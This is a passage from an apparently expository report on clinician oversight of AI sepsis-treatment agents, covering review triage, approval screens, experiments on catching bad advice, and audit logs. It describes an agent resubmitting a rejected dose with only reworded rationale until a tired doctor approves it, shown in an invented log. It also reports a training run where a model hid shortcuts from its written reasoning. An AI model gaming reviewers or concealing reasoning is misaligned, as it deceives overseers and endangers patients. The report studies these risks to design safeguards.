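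Suppose a loop makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are bad. Disagreement between its models is a useful but imperfect warning. The 100 cases with the most disagreement include 20 of the bad recommendations, the next 100 include 10, the next 200 include eight and the remaining 600 include 12. A reviewer spends four minutes on each case and catches 70 percent of the bad recommendations she sees.

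| Cases referred | Bad ones among them | Caught | Bad ones that reach patients | Reviewing time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Most uncertain 10% | 20 | 14 | 36 | 7 |
| Most uncertain 20% | 30 | 21 | 29 | 13 |
| Most uncertain 40% | 38 | 27 | 23 | 27 |
| All | 50 | 35 | 15 | 67 |

The reviewer catches one bad recommendation per half hour of work in the most uncertain tenth of cases, but needs nearly five hours per catch in the most certain 600. Reviewing everything still prevents the most harm, provided the reviewer stays equally alert. If the extra load lowered her detection rate from 70 to 40 percent, she would catch 20 bad recommendations in 67 hours. Reviewing only the most uncertain fifth would catch 21 in 13 hours.

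A rule that refers patients to a clinician when the models disagree mainly misses errors that all the models share. In the earlier example of confounding, five networks trained on the same records would probably agree that the effective treatment was harmful, so the rule would refer no patients.

A hospital could guard against this by also sending the reviewer a random sample of the cases that the rule did not refer, to check whether the rule works. In the confounding example, a doctor who knew that the treatment worked would notice the problem within the first few charts. Less obvious errors take longer to find. If the hospital in the table referred the most uncertain fifth, 20 bad recommendations would remain among the other 800 cases, and a sample of 40 would contain about one of them. Utah's draft would not count this sampling as review of the 760 patients outside the sample.

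### Approving the final order

When the search ends, a doctor can approve, change or reject the order. She would normally see the dose, the predicted result and the agent's explanation. She can catch a drug the patient is allergic to, a dose that is plainly too high or a plan that conflicts with the patient's wishes. She can also catch an order based on old information, which *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* lists as a typical failure of agents. For example, she may know about bleeding that started an hour after the last update and may be missing from the agent's data.

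*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that oversight matters most before an irreversible or high-consequence action, and that a nominal final review is a poor substitute. A screen where the doctor approves fluid before anyone gives it meets this standard for timing. Whether the review is more than nominal depends on how much time and information the doctor has.

Time seriously limits how carefully clinicians can review orders. With one decision per patient every four hours, a unit of 20 sepsis patients would generate 120 orders a day. Approving them would take one doctor a full eight-hour shift at four minutes each, or ten minutes at five seconds each. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* says that a person who approves an order in under five seconds is not exercising meaningful oversight. It recommends setting an expected review time and tracking how often reviewers override the system,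 because an override rate near zero may mean that reviewers have stopped checking.

### What the approval screen leaves out

Even a careful doctor may not know how many candidates the loop scored, because a predicted 15 percent risk of death looks the same on the screen whether the loop scored one candidate or kept the best of 100. In the earlier example with 100 equally good candidates, the true risk was 20 percent.

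The forecast for the first dose SepsisAgent recommended for the 76-year-old man looks plausible on its own, because the strangest platelet counts were in the forecasts for the doses the agent rejected. A doctor who saw all three forecasts would have had good reason to distrust the simulator. She would also have seen that it predicted much better oxygen saturation on low fluid than on the chosen dose.

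Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, argue that because agents act in a loop, health care must govern the path an agent takes as well as its answer. For a treatment search, four items would expose much of that path. The evidence for them is uneven, and most of it does not come from clinicians reviewing treatments:

| Item | What it could expose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates scored, over all rounds | How much of the good score may be luck | Follows from the mechanism |
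| Rejected candidates, with their full predictions | A better option, or a simulator that gives absurd answers | Built but not tested on reviewers: Qin and colleagues include a treatment comparison in their report |
| Share of similar patients who received this treatment | A prediction that relies on extrapolation | Measured on past records: Pei and colleagues found 47 percent of R-LLMC's decisions far from practice |
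| Score from a model not used in the search | Errors peculiar to the model that guided the search | Tested on essays: Pan and colleagues found that a separate judge stayed close to human markers |

The number of candidates has to include those from reruns. If a doctor or an engineer runs the loop five times and keeps the best result, a screen that counts only the last run understates how many candidates were tried. No count can fully capture SepsisAgent's search, because thousands of practice courses shaped its proposals before it was used for the patient.

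A score from a separate model helps only to the extent that the two models make different errors. In the example with 100 candidates, an independent model would estimate the chosen treatment's risk at 20 percent on average. If its errors had a correlation of 0.5 with those of the first model, its average estimate would be 17.5 percent, and half of the first model's underestimation would remain. The correlation may be higher if both models were trained on the same hospital's records. The loop must also be unable to revise the treatment after receiving the separate score, or it will start to favor treatments whose risk both models underestimate.

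*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends showing reviewers the agent's clinical reasoning alongside the recommended action. This may help little with SepsisAgent, because it learned to justify decisions that had already been made. The candidate treatments and their scores are more trustworthy than its explanations, provided the software records them directly and the language model can't reword them. A separate AMA policy calls for decision support that gives physicians information they can "understand, evaluate, and trust", but a fluent explanation can lead physicians to trust a recommendation without giving them the information they need to evaluate it.

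A doctor with 120 orders to approve may not have time to read all of this. A screen could show the number of candidates and the share of similar patients for every order, and open the full comparison only when the treatment is unusual or the separate model's estimate differs. That would be a form of selective referral, and it would miss cases in which a common treatment is wrong but both models score it favorably.

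### Reviewing cases in groups

Some errors are visible only across many patients. If a simulator rates every high dose 4 points too favourably, a reviewer who looks at one order at a time may find each one defensible, even though the overall share of high doses has clearly risen. Suppose doctors gave the highest level of fluid in 20 percent of decisions, and the loop recommends it in 35 percent for similar patients. Over 500 decisions, the loop would recommend 175 high doses, compared with 100 at the doctors' rate.

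Dinc and Ardic suggest that hospitals track overrides and unusual patterns of action during use, and check over the longer term for falling performance and differences between patient groups. A monthly review might take a few hours, but it comes too late to help the patients it covers. Their outcomes can also mislead the reviewer, because a model that guides treatment changes the records the hospital uses to judge it.

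*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* accepts review after the fact as the main safeguard only if staff can readily reverse the agent's actions, there are too many actions to approve one by one, and the system reliably flags unusual ones before they do harm. Staff might be able to readily reverse a vasopressor adjustment, but they can't readily reverse a large volume of fluid.

Group review also requires a way to stop the system. The guide recommends that hospitals decide in advance what triggers an automatic pause, who may pause and restart the system by hand, how staff will work during a pause and how often to test the mechanism. For a sepsis loop, a sudden rise in the share of very high doses could trigger a pause. The plan for working during a pause is important because patients in the middle of treatment still need someone to set their next dose.

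### When a rejected plan comes back

A doctor who rejects an order will usually give a reason, which the agent can use to revise the plan. Often this is what she wants. If she writes that the patient has heart failure, the next plan should contain less fluid. But the agent could instead keep the same amount of fluid and add a sentence about watching for fluid overload. Her approval then becomes another score to optimize, and the agent may produce a plan that she approves but that is no safer than the one she rejected.

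Suppose that ten plans in a batch are bad and the doctor rejects a bad plan 80 percent of the time. If rejection is final, two of the ten get through. If the agent may submit each plan up to three times with only the wording changed, and each review is an independent chance, the probability that a bad plan gets through is

$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%,$$

or about five plans out of ten. Independence is a pessimistic assumption for a single doctor, who will probably recognise the plan and become more suspicious. It is more realistic when the shift changes and a colleague sees only the latest version. The estimate is also optimistic in one respect, since it assumes that the agent learns nothing from the objections.

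The experimental evidence for this risk is indirect. Doctor-R1's empty sympathy and the rewritten essays both got favorable ratings from software judges, and a physician may be harder to sway with wording. But physicians also get tired, which may make them less careful reviewers.

The danger grows if a hospital uses approvals as a training reward. The agent would then learn what persuades its reviewers in general and use it in every later case. Qin and colleagues' system also learns from experts, but in its manual mode the clinician enters a treatment and an expected outcome instead of approving a plan, which leaves less room for persuasion. A hospital could get a similar benefit by asking the doctor to record her intended dose before she sees the loop's recommendation, though this would take up some of the time the loop was meant to save.

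Several other limits on the loop are inferred from how it works rather than from experiments. The strictest makes rejection final. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* proposes a design in which the software logs and discards a rejected action without returning it to the agent. The doctor then writes the order herself. This prevents the agent from trying again, but it also blocks useful corrections, and a busy doctor may approve a mediocre plan to avoid the extra work.

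A milder limit is to turn the doctor's objection into a rule. If she rejects a very high fluid dose, the software removes it from the permitted list until new measurements arrive or she restores it. The agent can still propose something else, but it can't restore the dose by rewording its explanation. The hospital could also allow only one resubmission and show the next reviewer the rejected plan, the objection and what changed, so that the reviewer can easily recognise a plan that has a better explanation but the same dose.

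If a hospital calculates its override rate from final decisions alone, an order that two doctors rejected and a third approved counts as an approval. The hospital could check whether the agent is correcting its plans or only rewording them by counting rejections at the first attempt and tracking how often the treatment itself changed before approval.

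## Whether clinicians catch bad recommendations

A review step protects patients only if the reviewer recognises a bad recommendation. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted errors and counted how often doctors accepted them. A few studies have followed reviewers in conditions closer to ordinary work.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment most like a bedside review of a sepsis loop. In a simulation suite at Imperial College London, 38 doctors with recent intensive-care experience each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, using a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a "nurse" played by a researcher. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, saw an AI recommendation,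 and chose again. The doctor then answered the main question, which was whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the AI's doses automatically.

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI, and for each doctor they made four safe and two unsafe. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient with raised blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, reports that in a pilot, other intensive-care doctors agreed with 93 percent of the safe and unsafe labels.

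| | Safe recommendation (152 cases) | Unsafe recommendation (76 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor asked for a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average number of times the doctor's gaze settled on the AI screen | 700 | 960 |

About 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would therefore have gone ahead. The paper's headline rejection rate is higher, at 92 percent, because it also counts requests for a second opinion as rejections, on the assumption that a colleague would have caught the error.

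Even the 83 percent figure probably overestimates how often doctors would stop an unsafe dose. The doctors had no time pressure, had already chosen their own dose, and knew that the AI hadn't been tested on live patients. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, and all of those were extreme doses. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that defining "unsafe" this way could inflate the figure.

In the eye-tracking data, which cover half of the doctors, they looked longer at the AI screen after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one, but they didn't go back to the chart, the monitor or the patient any more often. They seem to have caught the errors by comparing the recommended dose with the one they already had in mind. That works for a tenfold overdose, but it would not work for a dose that was wrong because of something in the chart that the doctor had missed the first time.

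Each doctor had two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, first stopped an unsafe dose but then gave in and allowed it.

### Advice moves the dose

A doctor can reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. In the simulation, doctors changed their own prescription in 46 percent of cases after seeing the AI's recommendation.

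Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) measured this influence more closely in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to each prescribe fluid and vasopressor for 16 sepsis patients described on a computer screen. Depending on the patient, the doctor saw no advice, what other doctors had prescribed, what the AI Clinician suggested, or that suggestion with a list of the patient data that had influenced it most.

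The AI's suggestion moved the average fluid dose by 90 mL an hour, up or down, and the vasopressor dose by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with the doses of doctors who saw no advice. Seeing colleagues' doses had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. The suggestions were real outputs of a system that picks the dose with the best estimated value, so the experiment shows that advice selected this way changes what doctors prescribe. It can't show whether the prescriptions improved, because nobody knows the right dose for these patients.

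### Planted errors in diagnosis

Diagnosis usually has a right answer, so the harm from wrong advice is easier to measure. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent.

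*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They received suggestions from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

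About 70 percent of the doctors in the study consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors given error-free suggestions scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed suggestions scored 73.3 percent, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. The second group received flawed suggestions on only half of its cases. If it did as well as the first group on the other half, it scored about 28 points lower on the cases with flawed suggestions.

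*Black Box Warning* cites an older study from ordinary practice, in which a machine had wrongly read electrocardiograms as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and one patient in ten got unnecessary drugs as a result.

### Explanations have helped little

There is little experimental evidence that doctors catch more bad recommendations when they can see the AI's reasons, although developers often offer such explanations as the remedy. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians advice from deliberately biased models. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the biased advice made diagnoses less accurate, and pictures showing what the model had relied on did not remove the effect.

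Studies of treatment choices have found similar results. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* describes an experiment on antidepressants in which the incorrect recommendation was the drug that five experts had scored lowest for that patient. Nagendran and colleagues, discussing work of this kind, note that explanations did not protect clinicians from intentionally poor advice about psychiatric drugs. In their own study, adding an explanation to the AI Clinician's suggestion barely changed its influence (85 mL an hour with the explanation, 90 without). How closely doctors followed the advice was unrelated to how useful they said the explanations were.

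Explanations also add little when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* cites a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5 percent, but that gain was not statistically significant.

The simulated ward study is the most relevant to an agent that revises treatments, because two of its four explanations resembled what such an agent might show. One gave the predicted change in short-term mortality, and the other described how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives. Doctors looked at the explanations no more when the recommended dose was unsafe than when it was safe.

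Most of these explanations were charts, highlighted images or short notes. SepsisAgent writes a clinical argument, which might be more persuasive. The mammography review says fluent language could plausibly worsen automation bias, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

### Experience, effort and deciding first

Experience only partly protected the radiologists, and it had no clear protective effect in sepsis. Nagendran and colleagues found no meaningful link between years of practice and how closely doctors followed the AI. In the simulated ward, senior doctors stopped 83 percent of the unsafe doses and juniors stopped 79 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Juniors asked for a second opinion far more often (70 percent of the time, against 28 percent for seniors), so they may be safe reviewers if a senior doctor is available.

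The difficulty of checking the advice may matter more. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify. A predicted risk of death under a dose that nobody has given is very hard to verify.

If doctors decide before they see the advice, they can check it against their own decision. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from images, then saw an AI's answer and could change theirs. The published counts imply that when a clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the clinician kept the right diagnosis about 70 percent of the time. Deciding first can't help when the clinician makes the same mistake as the AI.

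It is also unclear how much it matters whether doctors consult an AI before or after forming their own view. In a randomised trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), both orders improved diagnosis compared with ordinary resources. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) reports that a clinician's view can make the AI's recommendations better or worse, so the doctor's own plan should not automatically go to the AI. A hospital that wants an independent check would have to record the doctor's dose where the loop can't read it.

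The largest gap in this evidence is that none of the experiments described here compared hurried reviewers with unhurried ones. Doctors in the simulated ward took as long as they liked, and those in Nagendran and colleagues' study spent about 80 seconds on each case. A doctor who approves 120 sepsis orders in a shift may have less time for each one and more interruptions.

### When unsafe advice is rare

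The error rates in these experiments were also far higher than a hospital would tolerate. The advice was wrong in a third of cases in the simulated ward, in half of the cases for the doctors in Pakistan who got flawed suggestions, and in 30 percent of the later mammograms. If 2 percent of a loop's recommendations were unsafe and reviewers caught 70 percent of those, then out of every 1,000 recommendations, 20 would be unsafe and 6 of those would reach patients. A unit that produces 120 recommendations a day would let through about five unsafe ones a week.

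Such a reviewer would see 49 acceptable orders for each unsafe one, which would probably make her less attentive. But these experiments did not vary how common the errors were, so they can't show how far her catch rate would drop.

Warning people that an AI can be wrong may help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 percent of participants who had been warned later said they had noticed errors, compared with 82 percent of the others. But it is easier to notice that an AI makes mistakes than to catch a particular one.

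Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians learn from their patients' outcomes. In the study, 105 physicians each decided whether to give an invented drug to 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70 percent of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. The physicians saw the outcome after every decision.

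In an experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians gave a drug to 89 percent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56 percent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer for both was 50. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to notice. They were given no other facts about the patients, so a doctor in practice would have more information. But treating sepsis is harder in another way, because a patient gets many treatments and no single outcome shows which dose was wrong.

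### Review as a routine job

Studies that plant errors can measure what reviewers miss, but not whether review improves the work overall, because a reviewer can also make a good plan worse. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI's work before and after review.

Researchers adapted AMIE, Google's conversational system for diagnosis, to interview patients without giving medical advice. It then wrote a clinical note with a diagnosis and a plan, and drafted a message to the patient. An experienced primary care doctor could edit both, and nothing went to the patient until the doctor approved it. Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. The 20 reviewing doctors did not know whether an AI or a human colleague had conducted the interview. Independent doctors rated the notes before and after the edits.

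The reviewers approved the message, sometimes after changing it, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. Their edits improved the diagnosis in four scenarios and worsened it in 13.

An automatic check found the leading diagnosis correct in about 82 percent of scenarios, so the reviewers had more room to make things worse than better. Some edits only shortened the AI's long notes, and Vedadi and colleagues suspect that reviewers and raters had different purposes in mind for the notes. The review was still useful, because the reviewers consistently corrected details that the AI had invented or misremembered, which they could check against the interview transcript. A doctor reviewing a treatment loop can check facts about the patient against the chart, but has nothing comparable for checking the forecast.

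Reviewing took doctors about 40 percent less time than full text consultations had in an earlier study, but the reviewers found it tiring. The underlying model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is now several generations old. A better model would make fewer errors, so reviewers would have fewer useful edits to make.

Doctors do not always adopt an AI's assessments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers looked for traces of the chatbot's assessments in doctors' notes. They could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's reports from those of doctors who had not. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial did not plant errors to test whether doctors would catch them.

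### When the model checks the clinicians

In the largest field studies, the AI checks the clinician's work instead of the reverse. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses AI Consult, a language model tool that reads the record during the visit and warns the clinician about possible mistakes. A green signal means no concern, a yellow one is optional to read, and the clinician must acknowledge a red one before continuing.

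*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians reviewed the written records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Better notes may account for part of the gain, because the physicians relied on those records. The researchers work for Penda, the county government and OpenAI, which made the model.

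*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 9,691 patients at the same company's clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others, with no significant difference after adjustment. The documented diagnoses and treatment plans were again better when clinicians had the tool.

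In the trial, experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and how clinicians responded to them. They judged 92 percent of the alerts safe and appropriate and 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The experts judged 72 percent of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. Even if they faulted every clinician who ignored an alert, clinicians had at least partly followed the advice in most of the cases judged unjustified.

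Penda's developers learned two lessons that apply to treatment loops. When the tool raised red alerts too readily, clinicians began to ignore them. When the advice arrived as the patient was leaving for the pharmacy, the clinician had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Doctors would probably be just as reluctant to change a treatment if a loop's warning reached them after they had told the family what would happen next.

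### Good advice that doctors reject

The alerts in Kenya show the opposite failure to automation bias, which is not using good advice. This failure is common. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to a language model. Access did not significantly improve their diagnoses, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than doctors using conventional resources.

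The ear study is more informative because it recorded what happened after each disagreement. Clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's 499 times. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these cases and were correct in 96 percent of them. They rejected it in the other 104 and were correct in only 32 percent. Professors rejected the advice about twice as often as trainees did, and were still wrong in most of those cases. This AI was accurate, and clinicians would be right to reject a less accurate one more often.

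Rejections are even harder to interpret for sepsis. Doctors in the simulated ward would have stopped 29 percent of the safe recommendations. Their prescribed doses had also varied widely before they saw any advice, so some were bound to disagree with any recommendation.

If the reviewers in the example above, who caught 14 of 20 unsafe orders, also stopped 29 percent of the 980 acceptable ones, they would reject 298 orders in all, of which only one in 21 would be unsafe. A hospital that counted every rejection as an error by the loop would greatly overestimate how often the loop was wrong. Training the loop on those rejections would mostly teach it the habits of whichever reviewers were on duty. Each wrongful rejection would also deprive a patient of whatever benefit the better dose would have brought.

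### Advice chosen for the lowest predicted mortality

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers wrote the errors themselves or the AI was making a diagnosis. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) comes much closer to the errors of a treatment loop. The software it used finds the 100 past situations most like the present patient's, groups them by which of 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment each patient received, and recommends the combination with the lowest death rate.

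Like CLARITY, the software chooses the option with the lowest predicted risk, although it has no language model and does not revise treatments. Chance can also affect its estimates, because a hundred cases spread over 12 treatments leave about eight for each, and one more or one fewer death would move a typical estimate by 12 percentage points.

The software's choices scored higher than the doctors' when evaluated by weighted importance sampling on the records of 6,928 patients. The advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and for those whose plausible treatments differed widely. It also seemed to shrink when more treatments were plausible, though that could be chance. Errors that grow with the number of competing candidates would produce this pattern. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest more simply that the best treatment is harder to predict in such cases.

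They then tested the advice on 228 American critical care physicians, using six difficult cases from real patients. Five sepsis experts, who did not see the software's output, had rated the 14 to 16 possible treatments for each case. A choice counted as optimal if it had the top rating.

| Advice shown | Optimal choices | If doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
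| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Although the advice was usually worse than the doctors' own judgement, doctors who saw a single recommendation did no worse than those who saw none. They may have done better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Doctors who saw the software's recommendation chose exactly that treatment 27 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for doctors who had not seen it. The increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones, so the doctors were not detecting bad advice. It seems to have helped that many settled on a treatment one step away from a poor recommendation, for example by accepting the fluid and changing the vasopressor. A few wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

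This rescue depended on a good treatment being close to the bad one, as it often was in these six cases. An error that a loop reaches by searching may be further from a good treatment. SepsisAgent chose the highest of five fluid levels for the 76-year-old man. If a low dose had been right for him, a doctor who moved one level down would still have given him too much.

The results also count against showing reviewers the alternatives on the approval screen. Doctors who saw two or three options did no better than doctors without advice, and one complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Doctors who saw options to avoid did significantly worse than those given a single recommendation. When the software warned against a good treatment, the share of doctors who chose that treatment fell from 15.5 to 4.1 percent. The screens did not show a full forecast for each option, in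 which impossible or contradictory values might reveal a faulty simulator, so that design remains untested.

Advice from a loop that selects plans by their score would probably also influence doses, since both this study and the AI Clinician study used advice of that kind. Explanations would probably still have only a weak effect. The 83 percent catch rate from the simulated ward probably does not apply, because those doses were extreme and a loop's mistakes can look like ordinary practice.

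None of these experiments showed clinicians a treatment that a language model had revised until a risk model predicted a good outcome. Researchers could test this directly using cases in which experts have already rated every treatment. Some doctors would see the language model's first proposal, and others would see the proposal with the best predicted outcome after many rounds of revision. Both groups would also see the predicted outcome and the written rationale. The researchers would then count how many poor treatments each group approved.

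## Audit trails and legal duties

When a patient gets worse on a dose that a doctor approved, the hospital needs to know whether the fault lay in the data, the risk model, the search or the review. The medication chart won't help much, because it would contain only one line about fluid even if the agent had scored nine doses, reached a safety limit and resubmitted a dose that another doctor had rejected.

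### What the record must contain

To reconstruct a single recommendation, an investigator needs all of this:

| Item | What to record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Every value the loop used, when staff measured it and when the software read it | Whether the loop relied on old or missing readings |
| Versions | Both models, the prompt template, the permitted treatments and the limits in force | Whether the same fault could still be affecting other patients |
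| Prompts | The full text the language model received, including earlier scores and any documents it looked up | What the language model had to work with |
| Candidates | Every treatment scored, over all rounds and reruns, with its full prediction | How much of the winning score may be luck |
| Limits | Each rule that blocked, changed or flagged a candidate | Whether the restraints worked |
| Screen | What the clinician saw, and for how long | Whether the review could have caught the error |
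| Decision | Who approved, changed or rejected the order, why, and what the patient then received | Who knew what, and when |

What the record must contain depends on how the system makes its final choice. R-LLMC uses a fixed rule, so its record would need the eight sampled candidates, the critic's value and level of disagreement for each, the cutoff, any tie-break, and whether the system had to fall back on a candidate above the cutoff. With that record and Pei and colleagues' description, an engineer could recompute the choice exactly. She could also calculate how likely the system was to make that choice, and so tell a typical recommendation from a fluke of sampling.

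SepsisAgent's decisions are harder to reconstruct because a language model makes the final choice. Running it again for the same patient may give a different dose, so the hospital has to store the model's original output. The forecasts would take little space to store. A unit with 120 orders a day, nine forecasts per order and 42 values per forecast would produce about 45,000 numbers a day.

Some developers already build this kind of logging. *TriAgent* (2026), from researchers in Qatar, describes a system for emergency departments that logs every module call, every similar past case it retrieves and every safety check. During development, the agent sometimes called its tools repeatedly until it reached a preset cap. Someone who saw only the final recommendation might not know this had happened. The researchers tested the system on 1,000 past emergency visits, using hospital notes to generate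 the patients' descriptions of their symptoms. They say a prospective study with clinicians is still needed to show any benefit to patient safety.

### An invented case

The invented log below records one decision about a 68-year-old woman with sepsis, made by a loop that picks the permitted dose with the lowest predicted risk of death.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:00:05 | Software reads the chart: mean pressure 63 mmHg (measured 13:58), lactate 3.1 mmol/L (drawn 08:40), 4.2 litres of fluid in the past 24 hours. No heart scan found. |
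| 14:00:06 | Language model version 14, simulator version 3.2, prompt 9. Limit in force: 5 litres of fluid in 24 hours. |
| 14:00:09 | Round 1: no treatment 25%, low fluid 24%, low vasopressor 23%. |
| 14:00:15 | Round 2: medium fluid 22%, medium fluid with low vasopressor 22%, very high fluid (1,000 mL) 17%. Limit blocks very high fluid. |
| 14:00:22 | Round 3: high fluid (700 mL) 18%, high fluid with low vasopressor 20%, low fluid with medium vasopressor 23%. |
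| 14:00:23 | Software selects high fluid. A separate model, not used in the search, predicts a risk of 24%. Doctors gave this dose to 3% of similar patients. |
| 14:00:31 | Language model writes the rationale, citing the raised lactate. |
| 14:06:10 | Doctor A sees the dose, the 18% risk and the rationale. |
| 14:07:02 | Doctor A rejects the order: "Heart scan at 12:30 shows poor function." |
| 14:07:20 | Agent resubmits the same dose. The new rationale adds "monitor closely for fluid overload". |
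| 15:02:11 | After a shift change, Doctor B sees the new version and approves it in four seconds. |
| 15:10:00 | Nurse starts the infusion. |
| 18:00:00 | Oxygen saturation has fallen from 95% to 88%. |

A log of final outputs would contain only the dose, the 18 percent risk, the second rationale and Doctor B's approval. Nothing in it would look wrong, because the dose was under the limit and a doctor had approved it.

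The full log shows several problems. The lactate reading was more than five hours old, and the heart scan had not reached the loop. After the limit blocked the largest dose, the search chose one that brought the total to 4.9 litres, just below the maximum. The loop had compared nine candidates, and its predicted risk for the one it chose was six points lower than the separate model's. If the simulator's errors had a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the earlier example, choosing the best of nine would account for about three of those points. Neither doctor saw the second prediction. Doctor B also didn't see Doctor A's objection, which the agent had answered by changing the wording but not the dose.

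A log of final outputs is enough to catch a dose above a fixed maximum, or to notice that high doses are becoming more common across the unit. Even the full log can't show whether confounding distorted the simulator's predictions, or what Doctor B was thinking during those four seconds. It also doesn't prove that the fluid caused the fall in oxygen, since sepsis can also cause this.

### The rationale is not a record of the choice

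In R-LLMC, the written rationale can't explain how the system chose a treatment, because a separate language model writes it after the system has fixed the treatment. The proposer and the critic use only the patient's current readings and running totals of past treatment, whereas the model writing the rationale can also use up to four earlier sets of readings. If it writes that lactate has been falling for 12 hours, that may be true and medically relevant, but the trend played no part in the choice.

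When a rationale is written after the decision, it is at least clear that the rationale didn't cause the decision. In SepsisAgent, the same language model writes the reasoning and chooses the dose, so a reader can easily assume that the reasoning determined the dose. But the model learned to reason from worked examples whose author already knew the doctor's decision.

Training can also widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which the company accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Google reports that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, while the share taken without mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Although this was a single run, a hospital that trained its agent to avoid rationales that reviewers dislike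 could get the same result, with the agent mentioning a doubtful reason for giving more fluid less often but still giving as much fluid.

The log should still include the rationale, labeled with the model that wrote it and the time. It is part of what the doctor saw, and a reader can use the chart to check its factual claims, such as SepsisAgent's claim that its 76-year-old patient had no kidney injury. To find out whether a stated reason influenced the dose, an engineer would need a test like Turk's, which changes one fact and runs the system again.

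### Monitoring across patients

Some faults show up only in the combined logs of many patients. Three measures are especially useful, and all three are easy to misread.

The *override rate* is the share of recommendations that clinicians change or reject. A fall from 20 to 5 percent could mean that the recommendations have improved or that reviewers have stopped checking them. The audit trail also records review times, which help distinguish the two. If the average review has shrunk from two minutes to ten seconds, it is more likely that reviewers have stopped checking. A second doctor could test this by reviewing a random sample of approved orders.

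Another measure is how far treatment has moved away from usual practice. Suppose doctors gave the highest level of fluid in a share $p$ of decisions before the loop arrived, and the share has now risen by $d$. If the hospital raises an alarm when the count is three standard deviations above what it expected, the rise will typically trigger it after about

$$n = \frac{9\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

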